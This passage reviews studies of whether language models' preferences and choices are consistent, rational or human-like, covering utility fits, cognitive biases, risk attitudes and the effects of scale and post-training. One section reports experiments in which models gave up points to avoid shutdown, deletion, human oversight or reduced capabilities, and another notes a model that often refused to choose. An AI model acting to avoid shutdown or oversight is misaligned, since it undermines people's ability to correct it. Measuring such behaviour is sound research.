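In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for errors like this in six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels and asked each model for the highest price that person would pay for an item. In separate conversations, they showed the model two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to like both offers equally.

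A model's estimates of what a traveller would pay for two flights should agree with its answer about how much one price must change to make the offers equal. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $500 for a flight listed at $360 and up to $450 for one listed at $300. The traveller would gain $140 from the first flight and $150 from the second, so the second could cost $10 more before the offers were equal. If the model instead says that the second must become $20 cheaper to match the first, that answer favours the first flight, although the model's estimates favour the second.

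Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and found the set of values that best fit a model's average answers. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices. The last column shows in how many of 48 comparisons the model clearly favoured different offers under the two kinds of question.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
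| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

For each model, no single set of values could explain all of its answers. The three proprietary models had smaller errors than the open ones on apartments and hotels, which is some sign of improvement with capability, but their hotel values were still off by nearly a fifth of the price. The last column shows no such improvement. Claude had the most opposite choices, possibly because its answers varied less between attempts. An opposite choice counts only if both answers are clear enough to rule out chance, so contradictions can go uncounted in a model whose answers vary more.

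People make a similar mistake, called preference reversal, but Ford and colleagues didn't test people on these questions, so the models could be more or less consistent than the customers they stand in for. The questions were also about what somebody else would pay, so a model might have a stable ranking of its own and still be bad at estimating what a stranger would pay from a description.

### Preferences that don't work as incentives

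Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models act on their utilities as well as reporting them. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared each answer with the utilities of all the options. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. However, the questions were still about what the model would choose, so this test is close to the original one.

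In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences affect how well models work. They first asked seven models to choose between policies and between saving different numbers of people or animals. Thurstonian utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted the held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The models also almost always preferred to save more members of the same group.

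The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. Each comparison used two versions of the same task, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the results without seeing the promised outcomes.

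Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. A larger gap in utility made no clear difference, and the models produced no better work when they could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help.

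The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to try hard, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Harmful outcomes lowered quality, so the models didn't ignore the promised consequences, but that effect may come from training against helping with harm rather than from the utilities Zhou and Ackerman measured. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, or their training may have taught them to put in the same effort for any harmless cause.

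The models' choices between outcomes were still consistent. But the result weakens the case that a well-fitting utility function is evidence of goals that guide a model's other behaviour. If a utility function fits more capable models' choices better, that may only be because those models are better at answering questions about preferences.

### What survives of the link with capability

Among models already trained to answer questions, the more capable ones usually stay closer to a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues' figures are useful because a model doesn't automatically score better by answering more decisively. A model that follows its ranking with the same probability p on every pair satisfies strong stochastic transitivity whether p is 0.6 or 0.99. The table shows how far each model fell short of this condition on average, in percentage points, beyond what a single noisy ranking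 would produce.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.0 | Not reported |

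The smallest model has the largest shortfall on every task, and the three largest models do best on the jokes. The main exception is Qwen 3.6 35B, which is almost perfectly consistent about city populations but more than twice as inconsistent about the moral dilemmas as the older, smaller Qwen 2.5 14B. Other studies have found tasks on which larger models choose less rationally. Seven models from five developers are too few to establish a general trend. This measure may also overstate the consistency of indecisive models, because a model that answers close to 50% on everything can't have a large shortfall.

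Small models do well when the options are easy to compare. The 8B Llama ranked portfolios almost perfectly, and in Zhou and Ackerman's preference test the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached 93.6% accuracy, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Small models had more trouble when Wang and colleagues put 25 decisions in one prompt, or when Chawla and colleagues asked about obscure isotopes. Limited capability would produce this pattern, because a model that misreads a question or only partly knows a fact will sometimes choose against its own ranking. People's stable preferences can also look unstable when the test is harder.

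But every model in these experiments had received further training after pretraining, which could also teach a model to give firm, repeatable answers. Researchers would need to compare base models of different sizes from one family, matched on decisiveness, to attribute the consistency to pretraining. To attribute it to the later training, they would need to change the training examples while keeping the base model the same.

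## Larger models that choose less rationally

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases. The larger and newer models were better at judging probability and evidence, but they gave fewer rational answers to questions about preferences.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues tested three models from each of four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama): a large recent model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Each model answered every question 100 times. Six questions tested preferences, and the other ten tested beliefs, such as whether a coin that keeps landing heads is due for tails. They labelled each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or other.

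In the first part of one preference question, the chooser has received $1,000 and can take another $500 for sure or an even chance of another $1,000. In the second part, the chooser has received $2,000 and must either lose $500 for sure or take an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and the gamble in the second, so their choice depends on the wording. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 attempts. Llama 3 70B took the sure amount in both parts.

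The table shows the most common kind of answer from the four large models on all six preference questions.

| Bias tested | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating gains and losses differently | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like | Rational |
| Loss aversion | Rational | Human-like | Human-like | Rational |
| Misweighting probabilities | Rational | Other | Other | Other |
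| Judging one decision in isolation | Human-like | Other | Human-like | Human-like |
| Ambiguity aversion | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Rational | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like |

Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On beliefs, however, larger and newer models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

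Across the four families, the large recent models gave rational answers about preferences 23 percentage points less often than the older models and 33 points less often than the smaller ones. On beliefs, they gave rational answers 41 points more often than the older models and 24 points more often than the smaller ones. The evidence that size makes preferences more human-like is weaker, because the larger models gave human-like answers 22 points more often than the smaller ones but this gap was not statistically significant. The thousands of answers about preferences also came from only six questions, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

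An answer that this study counts as less rational can still be consistent. A model that took the gamble in both parts of the $1,500 question would be choosing consistently, because the wording wouldn't change its choice. Bini and colleagues would still label its answers "other" because they define the rational answer as the cautious one. Loss aversion is another doubtful case, because turning down a 50-50 bet with a slightly larger possible win than loss doesn't break any axiom.

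Ambiguity aversion is a clearer case of inconsistency, and all four large models showed it every time. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices, because red and black can't both have a chance below 50%.

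Two further experiments produced a similar split. In the first, models looked at a chart of a randomly varying quantity and predicted its next values. Each value was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 10, but someone who believes ρ is 0.6 will predict 30. The smaller models overestimated ρ, as people do. The larger ones came close to the true value, but they too showed the human bias when forecasting five steps ahead. In the second experiment, models decided how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart, and visually striking price movements generally influenced the larger models more than the smaller ones.

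A single model can also estimate probabilities well and still choose badly. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment in which irrelevant cues changed models' recommendations, although their probability estimates stayed close to the correct ones.

### Two untested conjectures

Bini and colleagues suggest that larger and newer models have more human-like preferences partly because developers rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also suggest that beliefs improve partly because larger models are more capable, with more training data and computing capacity to help them work out what is statistically true.

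Their comparisons can't test the first conjecture because developers had used human feedback on all 12 models, and the study didn't measure how much each received. Comparing base models with their tuned versions would help. Anyone who holds the conjecture also has to explain why human feedback would pass on people's biases about gambles but not their mistakes about probability. One possible explanation is that raters can check a probability against a correct answer but can only judge whether a preference sounds sensible.

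The second conjecture is just as hard to test because so much else changed between models. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, but it also changed other parts of the training. Most of the closed models' sizes are unofficial estimates. GPT-4o, which the study treats as a smaller version of GPT-4, scores higher on the MMLU knowledge test, 88.7 to 86.5. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered only half as many belief questions correctly as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but their MMLU scores are almost the same, 81.0 and 81.9, so general knowledge, at least as MMLU measures it, can't explain the gap.

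Llama 3 8B and 70B have similar designs and training data, so a difference between them is better evidence for an effect of size than a difference between the other pairs. But comparing them can't show what the extra data contributed in newer models. Both had also received human feedback, so size might matter only because it changes how a model responds to that feedback.

A rival explanation for the human-like preferences is that models copy them from text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about two invented currencies of equal value. In one version, the prompt reported that people preferred 12 units of the first currency to 11 of the second. This preference isn't evidence that people like the first currency more, since 12 units are worth more than 11. The models still tended to favour the first currency in their own choices.

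In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models research summaries that described loss aversion as a bias. The stronger the bias reported in the summary, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were. The prompt had told the models to use only the information provided, so some of this effect may have come from following that instruction. But Bini and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models a summary of prospect theory, the standard account of how people misjudge gambles, and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. The share of rational answers was 29 percentage points lower than when models were simply told to act as a rational investor.

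These experiments changed the prompt, not the training. They show that models readily copy human biases described in the prompt, which makes it plausible that pretraining on human writing has a similar effect. If so, larger models could pick up more human biases by learning more from the text, without any human feedback.

### Tests on newer models

Eleven of the 12 models date from 2023 or 2024, and the other from 2022. Nobody seems to have published results for the same sixteen questions on 2026 models, and old results may not hold for newer models. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), a study of a different bias, reports that newer models made noticeably different choices when its experiments were rerun in January 2026.

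The closest study to a repeat is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which offered 15 OpenAI models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The study used these choices to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it would value as much as the gamble. A model that always takes the higher expected value switches to the sure amount at about 10 tokens, which appears as 9.5 on the study's scale because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens.

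For the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6, so the newer models were less like cautious humans on this test. Newer models also generally gave steadier answers when the layout or answer format changed, and within each generation the larger models were steadier than the smaller ones. But the test covers only one kind of gamble, with no losses, unknown odds or delays, so it can't show whether newer models would do better on Bini and colleagues' questions.

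Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate expected values. Early models came closer to the expected-value answer when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. This suggests that capability is the cause, although training could also have taught newer models to calculate by default.

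Models can also give steady answers without calculating. When a scenario stated that a bad result would trigger a specific disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, some models avoided the gamble, and changes in wording hardly affected their answers. Mikaelson and colleagues think a model answers steadily whenever the situation leads it to apply one clear rule, whatever the rule is.

Claude Opus 5 is an exception to the trend of more capable models coming closer to maximising expected value. Its certainty equivalent shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately, while those of three other frontier models didn't shift. It also turned down favourable gambles in many realistic scenarios, often citing duties or indirect consequences not reflected in the numbers. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose.

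Some models also become more cautious as the stakes rise. Claude Sonnet 5 valued an even chance of $5 or $15 at about $9, but an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at only $7.6 million. Three other frontier models showed the same pattern, while Llama 4 Maverick and the small Qwen3 8B kept their valuations close to expected value at all stakes. People also become more cautious at high stakes, so the frontier models are more human-like in this respect. This doesn't necessarily make them less consistent, because a single utility function can produce the pattern. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know whether the pattern comes from human behaviour in the training text or from later training that encourages caution.

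Evidence on the other biases is patchy. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports only weak loss aversion in nine models. The models weighted losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as gains, whereas people weight them about twice as heavily. But Tak and colleagues found substantial ambiguity aversion in a Qwen3 reasoning model, so this bias is not confined to the older models.

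Framing can still have large effects. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models, including the reasoning model o3, to choose among three options with the same expected value. The models chose the riskiest option 86% of the time when a sports team was behind, but only 1% of the time when the game was tied. The situations differed as well as the wording, and a team 15 points down has good reason to gamble. The effect disappeared when Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 similar choices in purely mathematical form.

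### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

A larger model can also become less predictable in a narrower sense, in that more of its remaining errors are random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its errors are random.

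In one experiment, Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters answered each MMLU question 30 times. The questions were sorted by difficulty, measured by the length of the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance across attempts fell with model size. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy.

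Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model is less erratic overall. If a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 25% is variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, of which 50% is variance, then the small model's variance is 0.10 and the large model's is only 0.05.

| | Total error | Variance | Bias² | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25% |
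| Large model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

The large model's variance is half the small model's, but its share has doubled because bias fell even faster, from 0.30 to 0.05.

The share of error due to variance sometimes has to rise as a model improves. If a model gets a question with two possible answers right with probability p, and we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance share, or error-incoherence, is therefore p, the model's accuracy. When accuracy on such a question improves from 60% to 90%, error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the model's answers vary less. Across many questions the share can still fall, as it did on the easy ones, if most of the remaining errors come from questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

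Error-incoherence also rose with the length of reasoning in all the models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. This could be partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but the pattern held when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had a higher variance share, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. A long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling, and may not itself cause the randomness.

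Error-incoherence differs from inconsistent preferences. It applies only to questions with a correct answer, and there is no correct answer to whether tea is better than coffee. It also treats each question separately, so it can't detect contradictions between answers to different questions. A model whose choices always form the same cycle has no variance, while a model with a stable ranking that departs from it one time in ten does. The measure is closer to decisiveness, but it counts only the variation that contributes to errors. Hägele and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that a single ranking fits larger models better.

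### Trade-offs in GPT-4o and GPT-5

Another apparent decline comes from *Beyond Mimicry*, an earlier study of trade-offs by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025). They gave eight models a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points, and told them to maximise their points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: shutdown, possible deletion, human oversight, reduced computing power or restricted capabilities. In the sixth, choosing 2 also brought free time. The penalty or reward ranged in size from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

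In all six versions, GPT-4o took the 3 points less often as the penalty or reward grew. According to the paper, the newer GPT-5 did so in only three: deletion, shutdown and restricted capabilities. The paper's table also shows a statistically significant effect for reduced computing power, but GPT-5's choices varied by only 6 percentage points in that version.

GPT-5 made fewer trade-offs, but that doesn't make it less consistent. Taking the 3 points every time is a consistent policy that follows the instructions, and GPT-5 mostly stuck to it. The fitted curves imply that it took the points about 97% of the time with no shutdown and 66% of the time with the longest shutdown. It gave them up more than half the time only when it faced possible deletion.

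In the shutdown version, GPT-4o's fitted curve implies that it took the 3 points only about 10% of the time at level 0, when there was no shutdown to avoid. It gave up points for no benefit, perhaps just because the prompt mentioned shutdown. A model's choices can therefore follow a statistically significant trend across the levels even when some of them make little sense.

Newer models do not always show fewer trade-offs either. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed none, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed them in all six versions. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with different priorities from GPT-4o, but they compared only finished models and could not vary the training.

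## Swapping instruction data between models

Researchers can test which part of training makes the difference by training one base model further in several ways and comparing the results. A group in Israel did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment and choice, and found that a model's pattern of biases depended more on its base model than on its instruction data. Later training changes how models answer and usually makes them less like people, but there is little sign that it makes their choices more consistent.

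### Biases that appeared after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models from three families with their instruction-tuned versions, testing for three biases. The decoy effect is choosing an option more often once a clearly worse version of it is added. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true rather than whether it follows from the premises.

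The certainty effect is a breach of expected utility. In one example, the chooser first picks between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. Many people take the $4,000 gamble the first time and the sure sum the second time. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice means that

0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000), but the second choice means the opposite.

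The table shows how much more often each model gave the biased answer when the question invited the bias than when it didn't. A score of 0.67 is a difference of 67 percentage points, and a negative score is a shift away from the human bias.

| Bias | GPT-3 | GPT-3 tuned | T5 | T5 tuned | Mistral | Mistral tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
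| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, expensive option | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy effect, cheap option | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger in the tuned model in every family, but the decoy results were mixed. The tuned GPT-3 in the table had also been trained on human feedback. A version with only instruction tuning scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, so human feedback may have strengthened the effect further.

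A base model can score near zero without choosing well, because a model that answers at random or always picks the first option does the same thing in both versions of the question. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. They used the choices that the tuned models wrote out, but for the base models they checked which of the possible answers had the highest probability. Instruction tuning could therefore have created the biases, or made the models understand the questions well enough to show biases they already had.

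### The cross-tuning experiment

To separate these explanations, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) swapped the instruction data of two models, a method they call cross-tuning. The models were OLMo 7B, an early member of the open Olmo family, and Google's T5 11B. OLMo is normally trained on a set of conversations called Tulu-2, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each model separately on each dataset. The two models trained on Flan should have similar biases if biases come from instruction data, whereas the two versions of OLMo should if biases come from the base model.

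The researchers trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing 12 models. A seed is a number that controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. To save computing time, they trained only a limited set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models still achieved at least 85% of the MMLU gain from the developers' own tuning.

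All 12 models took tests for 32 biases. Most tests describe a business decision in two versions that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter. In the anchoring test, for example, a manager decides how much of the company's testing equipment to give to a new protocol. One version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, which tends to pull people's answers toward that number. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means the detail made no systematic difference.

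Changing only the random seed could make a large difference. T5 trained on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect across its three runs. For OLMo trained on Tulu-2, the bias toward keeping things as they are ranged from −0.53 to 0.27. A study that compares one base model with one tuned version could therefore find by chance that tuning creates or reverses a bias. Averaging scores across seeds helped, but the averages still correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the developers' own tuned models.

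Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points grouped more naturally by base model or by dataset. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The model's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a grouping is the average over all the models. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap.

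| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base model was clearly better than chance. In a more detailed analysis, which used 6,000 scores from separate scenarios, both groupings did better than chance, with silhouettes of 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for dataset. A standard algorithm that looked for two groups without any information about training also divided the models by base model, with two exceptions.

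These groups are only weakly separated, however. Models with the same base were about 11% closer together than models with different bases, while models that shared a dataset were 4% closer than models that did not. The base model mattered more than the data, but much of the variation came from neither.

As a check, Itzhak and colleagues analysed six models that other researchers had trained, three from Llama 2 7B and three from Mistral 7B. Each was trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by dataset, almost the same as before. The other researchers had trained all the parameters, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the shortcut in the main experiment. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a division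 picked at random has a one in ten chance of being the best one.

Tulu-2 also includes some material from both Flan and ShareGPT, so the datasets in each comparison partly overlapped. This may have made instruction data look less important than it is.

### What the swap leaves open

Each base model learned from each instruction dataset, so the instruction data can't explain the difference between the base models, but anything else that distinguishes them could. T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so "pretraining" here covers everything set before instruction tuning. The check with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also helps here, because those two models are much more alike in size and design.

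The experiment also concerns the pattern of biases rather than their overall strength. If instruction tuning tripled every bias in both models, one might go from scores of 0.1 and −0.1 on two tests to 0.3 and −0.3, and the other from −0.1 and 0.1 to −0.3 and 0.3. The models would still group perfectly by base model, even though tuning had caused two-thirds of each bias.

The published scores allow a rough comparison of bias strength between the two datasets. Averaging the seeds and then ignoring the direction of each bias gives OLMo a mean score of about 0.11 with Tulu-2 and 0.10 with Flan. T5's mean is about 0.07 with Tulu-2 and 0.09 with Flan, so neither dataset produced the higher score in both models. The tables omit the untuned models' scores on most of the tests, so they don't show how much bias instruction tuning added or removed overall. OLMo's original tuning had lowered its certainty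 effect score from 0.00 to −0.13, so the increases in the 2023 study don't always occur.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about choice consistency. Some of the 32 biases, such as framing and the endowment effect, are inconsistencies in preferences, but others, such as stereotyping and underestimating how long a task will take, are not. None of the tests measures preference cycles. Itzhak and colleagues also didn't vary model size within a family or apply reinforcement learning, so both remain possible causes of consistent choice.

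Another comparison suggests that models built from the same base can have different preferences. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3.1, which another developer made from the same base. Their preferences over 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, whereas Llama's correlated at about 0.6 with those of DeepSeek, GLM and GPT. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37.1% of the time, and its preferences didn't correlate strongly with any other model's, so much of the difference may be noise.

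### Transitivity and values before and after tuning

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) compared the transitivity of choices made by five Llama base models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the tuned version of each. The models chose between gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people's choices. One set runs in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have such similar chances that a person may just take the larger prize. The chances at the two ends are obviously different, so the same person may take the likelier prize there and complete a cycle.

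Each model saw every pair in both orders, six formats and ten random seeds. Song and colleagues then applied two tests to the pooled answers. The ranking test asks whether the more frequent choices form a single ranking. The mixture test asks whether the answers could come from a model that switches between several transitive rankings, which requires for any three options that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

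Of 600 tests, 11 showed substantial evidence of a violation. All 11 involved tuned models, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Tuned models made up half of the tests, so they failed less than 4% of the time.

The base models may have passed because they were indecisive, so tuning does not necessarily damage transitivity. If a model always picks the gamble listed first, pooling the two orders gives 50% for every pair, and the left side of the formula is 0.5, well below the limit. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, reaches 1.1 and fails, even though its usual choices form a ranking. Answers near 50% would pass the mixture test comfortably but lie on the boundary of the ranking test, and the base models' answers did consistently fit the mixture test better. Song and colleagues suspect instead that tuning made the models' answers more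 variable. The base models' choice rates would help show which explanation is right.

A similar doubt applies to the finding in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) that base models answer questions about values more consistently than tuned models. The researchers asked groups of related questions on topics such as euthanasia and measured how much a model's answers shifted within each topic. On their scale, zero is perfect consistency and a complete reversal scores about 0.46. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.12 as a base model and 0.19 after tuning, while people averaged 0.29. Most of the tuned models, though not Llama 3, were also less consistent when the wording of a question changed.

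The scale compares probabilities, so it penalizes a changed answer less when the model's preferences are weak. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% on one question and 45% on the next scores about 0.04, while a model that goes from 95% to 5% scores about 0.38, even though both have changed their usual answer.

The results by topic fit this explanation. On a scale where 0 is perfectly consistent, the base model's scores ranged only from 0.07 to 0.20, while the tuned model scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Tuning seems to have given the model firmer answers, which agreed with one another on some topics and clashed on others. Some of the clashes may not be contradictions, since a person might reasonably think that euthanasia is morally acceptable but should stay illegal. Moore and colleagues couldn't trace the cause because the developers hadn't released their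 tuning data.

### Less human-like is not the same as more rational

A much larger comparison casts doubt on Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human feedback gives models more human-like preferences. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They tested how well models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted each response from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

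Every kind of training after pretraining made the models' predictions of people worse on average, by 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. These effects are small but appeared in almost every comparison. The gap between base and instruction-tuned models also grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so worse pretraining doesn't explain the growing gap.

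Tuned models tend to be more certain, and this alone could have made their scores worse. Suppose 70% of people choose A, and a base model gives A a probability of 70% while a tuned model gives it 99%. Both models would predict A and be right 70% of the time. But Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response, where lower is better. The base model would average 0.61 and the tuned model 1.39, because the tuned model gives B a probability of only 1% and 30% of people choose it.

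To check this, they counted how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's answer. If tuning had only made the models more certain, this share would have stayed the same. It fell, so tuning must also have changed which answers were most likely.

This doesn't refute the conjecture outright. Bini and colleagues asked six questions about preferences, whereas Psych-201 ranges from word recognition to memory. Binz and colleagues found losses in every area, but the largest were in language and reasoning. They also compared base models with finished ones, so they can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the instruction tuning that came before it. Their results do rule out the idea that tuning makes models more human-like in all areas.

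Further training can make models more or less human-like, depending on what it rewards. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, which Binz and others had earlier trained on part of the same data. It predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, even in tasks it hadn't seen.

A model can also become less human-like without becoming more rational. For example, a model that always picked the second option would predict people's choices badly and make bad choices itself. To learn whether tuning makes models more rational, researchers have to compare the models' answers with a rational standard as well as with people's answers.

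In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and tuned versions from the same developers predicted people's choices in simple games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons on bargaining and other games with several rounds. The tuned model predicted better in games with a single round, by 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28.

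For the single-round games, Shapira and colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. This is some evidence that tuning moves models toward the equilibrium. But people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it, so in these games a model could move closer to the equilibrium just by predicting people better. A model could also match the equilibrium in every game without having a stable ranking of outcomes, because each equilibrium applies to only one game.

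The lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that tuning made predictions worse in every area. The difference may come from the prompts, which in Psych-201 include everything the participant has done so far. Shapira and colleagues found that tuned models had the advantage in the first round of most games but lost it from the second round on, once the players had a history. Tuned models may be worse at using a person's past behaviour. The scoring also differed, because the lottery comparison used correlations, which don't penalise a model for being too certain overall.

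### How later training sets a model's opinions

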